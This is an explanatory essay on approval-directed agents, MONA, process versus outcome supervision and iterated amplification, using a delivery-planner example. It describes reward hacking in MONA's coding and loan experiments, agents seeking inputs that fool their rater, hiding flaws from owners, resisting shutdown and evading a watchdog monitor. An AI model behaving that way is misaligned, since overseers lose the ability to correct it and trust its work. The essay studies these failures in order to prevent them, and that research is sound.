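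Hugh can prevent this by making the ratings reflect how much is at stake. Suppose he would give an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it costs only a few minutes, and still give 0 to driving onto a collapsing bridge:

$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99 \qquad \text{detour: } 0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.995$$

Arthur now takes the detour. Hugh could also rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and mark down a reckless crossing even when the bridge holds. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

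Rating actions is also much easier for Hugh than rating whole futures. Someone writing down a goal for a very powerful agent might have to judge worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To rate an action, Hugh needs to know what Arthur knows "and nothing more". If Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given Arthur's evidence, not where it actually is.

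### Why mistakes should be milder

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is bored and rates everything carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh will probably notice and correct. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because its owners would change the goal if they found out.

The same reasoning applies to switching the agent off. If the dispatcher orders a stop at noon, a planner that minimises the day's driving time may score stopping as a loss. An approval-directed planner predicts a low rating for carrying on after the order, so it stops. This behaviour is part of what alignment researchers call corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that the design explains little about how a machine should doubt its own reasoning, because the design leaves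 the doubting to the overseer.

The firm also doesn't have to settle every hard question in advance. If its drivers win a longer lunch break, the dispatcher's ratings change, and so do the planner's choices. Christiano makes the same point about deeper questions, such as which theory of rational decision an AI should use. A goal-directed agent might keep a bad theory forever, whereas Arthur would drop one if Hugh approved of dropping it.

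Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. In a comment on his essay about act-based agents, he reported an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky worried that a predictor of people might generalise to the rule that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, but get the quantity slightly wrong. It could then predict approval for an action that maximised that quantity and killed the user.

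Christiano was "not impressed" by this objection. A person would find that prediction comically bad, so Christiano thought the dispute was about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. An uncertain agent can ask Hugh first, and Hugh would rate that action highly. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought Christiano's reply worked for an agent that picks actions much as people do. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action is more likely to choose one where the predictor is wrong.

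Carey's point seems right to me as a limit on the argument.

 

Most of a predictor's errors may be harmless, but a search for the top score doesn't sample them evenly.

### Giving Hugh some help

An overseer who must judge a very capable agent needs to be capable too. Christiano's answer is to let Hugh consult Arthur while he rates Arthur's proposals. By thinking for a long time, a weak overseer can judge an agent slightly smarter than himself, and that agent can then help him judge the next one. With $A_n$ for the $n$th version of Arthur, the process is:

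$$V_{n+1}(a) = \text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ with help from } A_n, \qquad A_{n+1} \text{ picks the } a \text{ with the highest expected } V_{n+1}(a)$$

At first the dispatcher rates stops without help. A few months later she can ask the planner which customers on this road have missed their slots lately, or what could go wrong if the van went to the garden centre first. Each answer is also an action, so she can rate it too, with more help if she needs it. Approval-based amplification is based on the same idea.

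Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thinks the main attraction of approval is that the overseer may only need to be slightly smarter than the agent. Such an overseer can notice when the agent makes a mistake or pushes a rule of thumb too far, and correct it. Giving an agent a goal safely requires an extremely intelligent overseer, because a goal that looks right may be slightly wrong. With approval, people could therefore start with a human overseer and a weaker AI, and improve both together. Shah's argument assumes that the agent has no relevant information hidden from the overseer.

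Christiano hopes that an agent can start anywhere within a wide range of good-enough behaviour and move towards the right behaviour, because it will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope that the first AI systems people defer to could improve their own alignment and wisdom if they started out good enough. Both hopes depend on the early versions being able to recognise an improvement. For example, if the dispatcher and her planner both overlook the same problem with heavy vans, their successors may overlook it too.

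### A version that engineers could program

Christiano later described a concrete version based on episodic reinforcement learning, which trains a model to score well within a short, self-contained episode. Here each episode is one decision:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. Usually the system just carries it out.
3. Occasionally the system sends a description of the action to Hugh instead. He gives it a score between −1 and 1, using as many AI assistants as he needs.
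4. Training makes high-scoring proposals more likely.

The objective is to maximise the expected score on the assumption that Hugh will review the action:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) \mid \text{Hugh reviews } a\,\right]$$

Later scores don't count towards the present decision, so training doesn't reward the model for an action that makes Hugh easier to please tomorrow. Since Hugh scores a description before anything happens, a lucky result can't raise the score.

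Christiano's design has two learning algorithms, so that each can rebut the other's misleading proposals. He considered it critical that Hugh also use additional approval-directed agents to look for faults. An earlier version passed every answer through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program first. Christiano dropped the watchdog after deciding that the more intelligent algorithms might find ways to communicate with it, and called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

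Reviewing only some decisions keeps the cost down. If a review costs ten times as much as a decision, and Hugh reviews one decision in 1,000, oversight adds 1% to the running cost. But Hugh sees most actions only after the system has taken them, if at all. He can correct a habit, such as leaving parcels in the rain, but he can't count on these reviews to prevent a single irreversible disaster. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes building very capable systems that ask for human approval before any important decision. He calls this a "leash", and admits that the idea has deep flaws of its own.

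Engineers could have implemented Christiano's version at the time, which was unusual for a proposal meant to work with very advanced AI. He didn't expect it to match the best systems in most fields. For instance, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than training it to explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. Researchers have since tested training on approval of single steps.

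### Limited by what Hugh can judge

Christiano wrote that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because an action has to look good to both. Hugh's relevant ability is judgement. Suppose the dispatcher, working alone, would send the van to the bakery. A planner trained by imitation learning would send it there too. The approval-directed planner can propose the far end of the zone, which she wouldn't have thought of but rates higher once she considers it.

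The human-level bound on each step is therefore weaker than the bound from imitation, though how much weaker depends on the task. With four stops to compare, anyone who can rate them all reliably can also choose the best one, so judging and doing are almost the same. They differ more when there are too many options for Hugh to list, as in designing a rocket. The system as a whole has no fixed bound. Christiano notes that an agent built from many approval-directed parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he regards this as an advantage.

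Christiano argues that an approval-directed agent can compete because the overseer supplies the foresight. Arthur needn't plan for a short day if Hugh rates each stop by whether it leads to one. If Hugh's ratings are consistent, a series of steps he rates highly should get him what he wants, much as choosing steps to minimise driving time produces a short drive. Christiano set a demanding standard for success, which is that an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that another AI can do, at a cost that isn't much higher and in a way its operator is happy with.

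Christiano thinks it is fine if people need a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds, and they can leave the evaluation to experts they trust. He offered this only as a solution until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is now.

### The garden centre

The hardest case for this argument is an action that is good for reasons no judge can see. In the table, going to the garden centre first gives the shortest day, but the dispatcher rates it at 0.30. Suppose every other dispatcher would rate it the same, and the planner's estimate comes from a pattern in three years of records that nobody can explain.

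If she rates the stop using only her own understanding, the van goes to the far end of the zone instead, and the day takes 11 minutes longer. Her AI assistants might find the reason for the stop, perhaps that the garden centre's only loading bay fills up at 9:00, which would let her rate the stop highly and avoid the delay. But some patterns may have no short explanation, or none that the assistants can find until they are much more capable. By then, the best planners will be using patterns that are even harder to explain.

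She could also approve the stop because similar trips have gone well before. People often reason this way, and Christiano thinks an overseer can't give up this kind of reasoning without losing competitiveness, but he accepts that it brings back some of the danger of training on results. For example, days that start at the garden centre might look short only because drivers there forget to switch on their trackers. A commenter gave a similar example: someone tries several defences for a computer network and keeps the one that produces no alarms, even though it only kept the alarm from detecting attacks.

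Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the problem for more advanced work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The AI can't use a model of its present supervisor to judge whether this is a good idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. One reader replied that the AI must have built the concept out of simpler ones, so engineers could reward it for explanations that the simulated supervisor understands. That would help with ideas that can be taught in a reasonable time. The argument that approval-directed agents can compete is therefore strongest for work whose reasons people can follow once they are explained, and weak for work that relies on unexplained patterns.

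### Looking for actions that fool the rater

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the basic structure is a mistake. An agent that looks for whatever gets the highest rating is also looking for inputs that the rater would wrongly rate highly. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing things his mother would evaluate as working hard. The second child has a reason to find out what fools her. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a rater secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

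Even random errors in Hugh's ratings make the best-rated option look better than it is, and the effect grows with the number of options searched. Suppose all the options are equally good, and Hugh's ratings are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one minute. The best-rated of 200 options will look about 2.7 minutes better than it is, and the best-rated of a million about 4.9 minutes better. Hugh could tolerate errors like these, but Turner worries about rare, enormous ones, such as when a message is so persuasive that Hugh approves of anything it recommends.

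The danger depends heavily on what counts as an action. Turner agrees that the danger should be fairly small when the agent has only a few options. A planner choosing among 200 stops has little room to deceive anyone. But if its action is a 300-word message, with 10,000 possible words in each position, there are $10^{1200}$ possible messages, and some of them might mislead almost any reader.

Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, explains why approval should at least block one kind of manipulation. An agent that wants a high rating in the future has a reason to brainwash Hugh, but if Hugh as he is now judges that plan, he will reject it. Byrnes sees something similar in people who take pride in being honest, who may badly want the respect of somebody they admire but refuse to win it by a trick, because they imagine what that person would think of the trick. Having the present Hugh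 judge plans protects him from attempts to change his mind later, but not from a description that fools him while he is reading it, which is the case Turner has in mind. Byrnes also points out that an AI would need to evaluate too many plans for a real person to judge, so a learned model of Hugh would have to do it, and the model might be easier to fool than he is.

Shah replied that there is a similar problem with Turner's alternative, which is to train an AI to care directly about the right thing, such as making diamonds. If the trainers sometimes mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing and reward the AI for it, they may end up with an AI that cares about pictures. Shah also argued that a rater needn't be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes, and that the rater could examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. These replies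 show that Turner hasn't established that approval is worse than the alternatives, but not that anyone can build a rater that good.

Christiano's own remedy is to apply approval inside the agent. Hugh's approval would also cover how Arthur thinks, so Hugh could reject Arthur's attempts to find weaknesses in his judgement before they succeeded. This would answer Turner's objection if it worked, but standard training adjusts a network's internal workings to produce better outputs, and Christiano left open whether engineers could make those workings follow approval instead.

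### When Arthur knows something Hugh doesn't

Even if Hugh is smarter than Arthur, he can misjudge an action because he lacks a particular fact. Suppose the planner has learned from old delivery records that one customer leaves for work at 8:35. It proposes arriving at 8:40, because a driver who finds nobody at home can leave a card and go in 20 seconds. The dispatcher doesn't know when the customer leaves, so she sees a prompt visit within the customer's time slot and rates it highly. Even if she is far more intelligent than the planner, her ratings train it to schedule visits when customers are out.

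Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. Formally, an overseer $B$ wants a weaker agent $A$ to choose an output $y$ that is good according to $U$, and rewards $A$ with $B(y)$. The reward works if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, which roughly means that $A$ can't predict when the estimate will be too high or too low. Here the planner can predict the error because it knows the customer will be out.

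The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought process as well as its proposal. The overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, as the LessWrong copy of *informed oversight* points out. Christiano thinks Hugh doesn't need to understand the agent completely, only the facts that bear on whether the action is good. He gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and probably contains no information its user lacks. The dispatcher could check a planner like that by reading its few coefficients. With a large neural network, she would first have to find out that it had information about when the customer left for work.

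## What happens when models are trained on approval of steps instead of results?

Christiano argued for approval-direction mostly from theory. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) come closest to testing it. In reply to a reader, one of the team traced the idea to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on an earlier experiment in mathematics.

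### Credit that stays with the step

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose an action $a$ in situation $s_i$ by different rules:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \max_a \; r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \max_a \; r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

In the ordinary rule, $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. In MONA's rule, $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast, which replaces the sum of later rewards. Because the training ignores later rewards, any foresight has to come from the overseer.

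A delivery planner that also sets customers' time slots can improve its punctuality score by promising very late slots. The firm calculates that score in the evening, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits part of it to the earlier choice of slots. Under MONA, the reward for that choice depends only on the dispatcher's opinion of the slots, and she has no reason to like late ones. This works even if she doesn't realize that late slots would raise the score.

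Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that it takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, so MONA does not stop it from fooling the overseer in a single step. They are betting that single actions are easier to check than long plans, and that engineers can keep each step small enough to do little damage.

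### Writing the tests and then the code

Programmers often write tests for a program before they write the program, and the main experiment followed that order. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, read a short Python problem in plain English, wrote ten tests that each gave an input and the expected output, and then wrote the code.

A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. This setup represents future work in which people rely on an AI to help define success.

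The team trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Every problem also had ten to twenty trusted tests that were not used in the reward, so the team could measure the code's actual quality. Because Flash already solved such problems well, the team told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had room to improve it.

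Both methods received exactly the same rewards at the same steps. Only the flow of credit differed. Test-writing counted for a tenth as much as the code, so, leaving small penalties aside, two strategies might have compared like this:

| What the model does | Credit to the test-writing step, ordinary | Credit to the test-writing step, MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes ten varied tests, and its code passes eight | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
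| Writes one easy test ten times, and its code passes all ten | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. MONA doesn't reward one kind of test over another, so it gives the model no incentive to change the testing habits it started with.

The runs matched this prediction. Both models improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, though the ordinary one was already writing narrower tests. Asked to capitalise the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by testing the same already sorted list ten times and returning the list unchanged, while the MONA model sorted the list. Later the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. It scored higher than the MONA model on the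 reward used in training but much worse on the trusted tests.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but poor evidence of how often the problem arises. Farquhar and colleagues say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make the hacking easy to see. The overseer was also stronger than the agent, because only the agent was told to be a bad programmer. And MONA itself did not prevent the model from writing code that just listed the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do so.

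### The other environments

In a second experiment, the model judged invented loan applications and was supposed to ignore nationality. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the team changed only the applicant's nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made little difference to its score.

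The third environment was a small grid game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculated the final rates from data DeepMind had released, so they are not an independent replication. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with reward hacking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. More tellingly, when Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from an agent that always hacked, the agent stopped hacking during training.

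The MONA paper also reports a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. It didn't, so the experiment failed because there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### How far the overseer has to see

A MONA agent can do little if its overseer has no foresight. When the team removed approval from the grid game, the agent could learn the task only if it was trained to optimize reward several steps ahead. Noisy approval had a similar but milder effect. A longer optimization horizon made up for a poor overseer, but the hacking returned when the horizon was too long. For most noise levels, an intermediate horizon worked well, but an engineer who couldn't detect the hacking would have trouble finding that horizon.

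With a good overseer, MONA can do better than imitation learning. Let $\pi$ be an expert's way of working, and suppose the approval is an accurate forecast of how things would go if the expert took over after this step. Then in every situation

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \;\ge\; V_{\pi}(s)$$

where $V$ is the total reward expected from there on. Suppose the dispatcher would normally send the van to the bakery, 4 minutes away, and would then need 177 minutes to finish the day. The far end of the zone is 12 minutes away, and from there she would need 162. An imitator goes to the bakery and takes 181 minutes. A MONA planner compares the totals, goes to the far end, and makes the same kind of comparison at each later stop. The human-level bound here applies to the forecast at each step, and the whole route can still be better than hers. But the theorem needs her forecasts to be right, and few people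 can predict their own day to the minute.

How she arrives at her forecast matters for safety too. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods, which for the dispatcher would run roughly from safest to least safe:

| How she rates the next stop | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| She asks whether it fits the way she would finish the route | It rules out plans she couldn't carry out herself |
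| She judges how useful it looks, with the planner finishing the route | It misses benefits she can't see |
| She asks a more powerful forecaster | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning the trick behind it |
| She finishes the route in a simulator and uses the score | The planner can steer her into completing a trick |
| She lets the planner finish the route in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator pays |
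| She waits for the evening's results | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model finished the job and the resulting score served as the approval. Nationality began to affect the decisions again, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. Keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps is therefore not enough if the overseer's approval itself depends on results.

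Heath replaced the grid game's perfect approval with small models trained to predict it. With the best of these, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so nobody yet knows whether a learned overseer would be safe after full training.

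### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always score lower on the reward it trains on, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. In the coding task, the extra reward it missed didn't reflect better performance. In the loan task, the agent did lose accuracy, but that accuracy had come from information the model was not supposed to use.

We can't learn much about competitiveness from either case. A better test would need trustworthy results and a best step that was good for reasons the overseer couldn't see, as with AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol. A reader asked for trials on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The team replied that they had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

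Another reader wondered whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would just learn to please its judge. Shah, the senior author, thought a fairly weak agent would be clumsy but still useful. If the overseer carelessly approved a click on the menu while the agent was booking a restaurant, they could approve going back on the next step. For reasoning too long for a person to follow, another contributor suggested having AI debaters argue over which next step was better while a person decided. The person would mark down any leap they couldn't understand, even a correct one, which would make the system easier to follow but plainly less capable.

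The same reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about the companies, but said that serious reward hacking was still rare and that ordinary training earned more of the measured reward. The team advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems and recommended better monitoring for them instead. They meant MONA for much stronger systems, whose reward hacking people might not notice.

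### Ought's case for process

Process supervision is less strict than MONA, because it often lets the rewards for later steps affect how earlier steps are trained. Ought wanted it for work whose results arrive too late to train on, and also because, in the long term, powerful systems would have no outcome measure to game.

Ought's test case was reviewing scientific literature. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements can define the question, search for papers, throw out weak or irrelevant trials and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or check each of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped. The plan depends on being able to divide hard work into steps like these.

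In 2022 Ought thought process-based systems were ahead. Most software used little machine learning, and used it mainly for small, understandable jobs like ranking search results. But Ought doubted the lead would last. Like Sutton, it pointed to fields such as computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training had overtaken structured systems. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and Ought thought their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

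Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist changes that improved results but made each module's role less clear. If one part of the system proposed such a change, another part could review and reject it. Ought admitted that this safeguard was much weaker than the incentive to get better results. It also wouldn't stop a competitor from accepting the change.

### Marking the working in mathematics

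Mathematics is convenient for comparing the two kinds of training because researchers can mark both the answer and the working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made this comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a DeepMind language model and school-level word problems. Some models learned by imitating complete worked solutions. Others saw only a few worked examples, then trained on those of their own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each model attempted each problem 96 times, and either a vote or a trained judge chose which attempt to use.

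| Training | Who picks the attempt | Wrong answers | Faulty working behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from a step judge | The same judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |
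| Imitation, then reinforcement from an answer judge | The same judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on answers thus produced nearly as many correct answers as training on steps, and it needed a label of one to four tokens (fragments of text) per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind those correct answers was more often faulty. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

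The system in the fifth row is the closest to Christiano's agent. At each step it generated 96 candidates, kept the one the step judge rated highest, and continued from it. The model then learned from the output. This system did about as well as the version with an answer judge, which is encouraging for training on approval.

However, final answers still influenced the training in several ways. The researchers built the step judge from one already trained on final answers. The people who labeled solutions for it saw only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and they were shown a reference solution for each. The researchers also used final-answer errors to choose which version of each model trained with reinforcement learning to keep.

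A judge trained only on final answers also learned to assess the steps. It agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. In other tasks, manipulating a user may be a very effective way to get a high rating.

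At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a judge based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. Its score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was right:

$$\text{score} = \prod_k P(\text{step } k \text{ is correct})$$

The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the judge picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on answers and 61.3% for a simple vote. The two judges had been trained on different data, but the step-trained judge also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

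The researchers also used final answers. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current judge rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, and they graded the judge's choices by final answer alone.

The step judge's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. This somewhat eases Turner's worry that searching for the highest rating will turn up the rater's mistakes. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the judge. An approval-directed agent would need such training, which would favor steps that look right much more strongly.

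### Why checking answers won in 2025

Having people label each step is expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Although this method scores individual steps, as process supervision does, it rewards them for their results, so a step that nobody understands gets full marks if every attempt from it succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA. Researchers also use results to score the steps of agents that act in the world. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so they estimate its value from the outcome.

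DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding both steps and results before settling on rewards for correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explored rewards for each step as well as for the whole solution. Later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended using fixed rules to assign rewards wherever possible, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code on test cases, because rules are hard to manipulate. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reasons at length before answering, and it learned to do so largely from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting.

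The method is simple. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution's reward $r_i$ becomes a score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in a solution gets the same score, including those in a mistaken step that the model later corrected. The training doesn't require a labeller or a judge of the steps.

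*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning step judges. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and harder to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs more training to stay up to date. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a model trained against a learned judge of helpfulness came to exploit the judge's flaws and could get worse at complex reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model learned to correct itself partway through a solution, and suggests that rewards for every step would have prevented this.

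DeepSeek's complaint about learned judges is that they can rate a single step as better than it is, a weakness that MONA doesn't fix. Checking against an answer key avoids this problem, but only where a key exists. This works for mathematics and much of programming, but helps little with the forecasts and policy decisions that Ought had in mind.

Researchers have kept working on step judges. *BioPRM* (2026) applies them to biology laboratory protocols and cites similar work in medicine, although *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that most research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is right. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing judges still usually fail on mathematics harder than the problems they trained on, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward because models still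 learn to exploit them.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tries to avoid learned judges by having ordinary code check each step against a declared specification. For the delivery firm, such a check could confirm that the next stop is a real address with an open time slot, but not that going there next is a good idea.

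## How does imitative amplification build on one person's ability?

The simplest way to keep an AI near human level is to have it predict what its user would do and then do that. On Arbital, Christiano calls such a system a "copycat". It wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its user would. To collect examples, the user operates the system by remote control, so that the user's choices have the same form as the AI's. In imitative amplification, the model also copies a person, but one who can consult the model itself.

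### What a copy gets wrong

Plain imitation adds no skill. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng that learns from an expert's demonstrations. This method can never outperform the expert, and it reproduces every quirk it can measure. If a dispatcher avoids the ring road because she once spent an afternoon stuck on it, a system that imitates her will avoid it too.

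A learner that can't copy perfectly may also copy the wrong things. Christiano's block-stacking robot, for example, matches its teacher best by knocking the pile over every time. This can also happen in a video game where the human player sometimes collects a star but the AI can't learn to. A program used to tell the two apart may come to classify any player that collects a star as human. An AI trained to fool that program will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

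Christiano's remedy is to have the person imitate the AI as well. In a game he describes on Arbital, an evaluator, Eva, tries to tell the work of Hugh, the person, from that of Arthur, the AI. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still doing the task properly. Hugh would therefore stop collecting stars. Arthur ends up with roughly the abilities that the two have in common, which can be less than either has alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving.

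This makes the imitation more sensible but the system weaker. To recover the lost ability, Christiano lets the person use AI assistants while demonstrating. He suspected that such demonstrations could go far beyond what people can do unaided, but he called it a big open question whether they could use all of the AI's abilities.

### The loop, one round at a time

Hubinger writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering a question with access to a model $M$. Training then repeats four steps:

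1. Pick a question $Q$.
2. The person puts a sub-question to $M$, reads the answer, asks another, and finally writes an answer $A$ to the original question.
3. Train the model to give $A$ as soon as it sees $Q$, without the sub-questions.
4. Start again, with the person now consulting the improved model.

The second step is amplification and the third is distillation. With $M_n$ for the model that the person consults in round $n$, the objective is

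$$M_{n+1} = \arg\min_M \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{A \sim \text{Amp}(M_n)(Q)}\big[-\log M(A \mid Q)\big]$$

This is the ordinary imitation objective with the helped person in place of the driver.

For the delivery firm, the dispatcher might start with questions she can answer well alone, such as how one van should order 8 nearby stops. Two rounds of amplification would then get the planner to 200 stops:

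| | What the dispatcher does | What the planner can then do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Orders 8 stops on her own | $M_1$ orders 8 stops |
| Round 1 | Splits 40 stops into five groups, asks $M_1$ to order each group, and joins the results | $M_2$ orders 40 stops |
| Round 2 | Splits 200 stops into five areas, asks $M_2$ to plan each area, and shares them among the vans | $M_3$ plans 200 stops |

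Combining the answers takes judgement. In round 1 she might see that the second group ends at 10:20 but the fourth includes a nursing home whose parcel is due by 10:15. Because she asks her sub-questions one after another, she can then ask for a version of the fourth group that starts with the nursing home. Nobody gives the planner a formula for weighing a shorter drive against a driver's lunch, so it has to learn this from how she combines the answers.

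*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how to run the loop without overworking the person. A second model learns to predict which sub-questions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. It then stands in for the person and produces most of the training examples. This model should need much less data than the main model because it only learns to take one step, but it needs constant updating because the person responds differently as the answers improve. The training questions must also cover the sub-questions, since a planner trained only on 200-stop problems would be no help with an 8-stop sub-problem.

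At first the model answers at random, so the dispatcher ignores it and training just teaches it to copy her. Later she does less of the route planning herself and more coordinating. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* presents this as a way to specify goals "beyond human scale" by showing how to break a task into parts. However, the accompanying experiments used only toy problems, with a program in place of the person.

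Although the work is divided carefully, the planner trains only on the question and the final answer. Dividing the work would be pointless for the 8-stop problem, because the dispatcher can just write down the answer. It matters when no one can produce a good answer directly, because it is then the only way to get an answer for the planner to copy. The planner can then learn its own way of reaching the same answer. This is important for competitiveness, since solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient than looking at the whole problem.

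### A very large team of dispatchers

After round 2, one answer from the planner replaces 31 tasks the dispatcher would otherwise do: splitting the 200 stops into groups of 40, splitting each of those five groups into groups of 8, and ordering the stops in each of the resulting 25 groups. At ten minutes per task, this work would take her about five hours.

With six levels of sub-questions below the first question, the bottom level alone has

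$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

copies of her, enough to handle 125,000 stops in groups of 8. The whole tree has 19,531 copies. Doing all of their work herself would take her 3,255 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. But no training example requires anyone to run the whole tree. Each one takes a single ten-minute piece of work and five calls to the current model, while the imaginary team behind the answer grows about fivefold every round.

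If the rounds went on for ever and the copying were perfect, the result would be HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it as Hugh with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the same machine. As an equation,

$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amp}(\text{HCH})$$

so another round of amplification changes nothing. Hubinger notes that reaching this limit would take an infinitely large model, unlimited data and unlimited training time. Christiano used HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", while admitting that it had plenty of problems.

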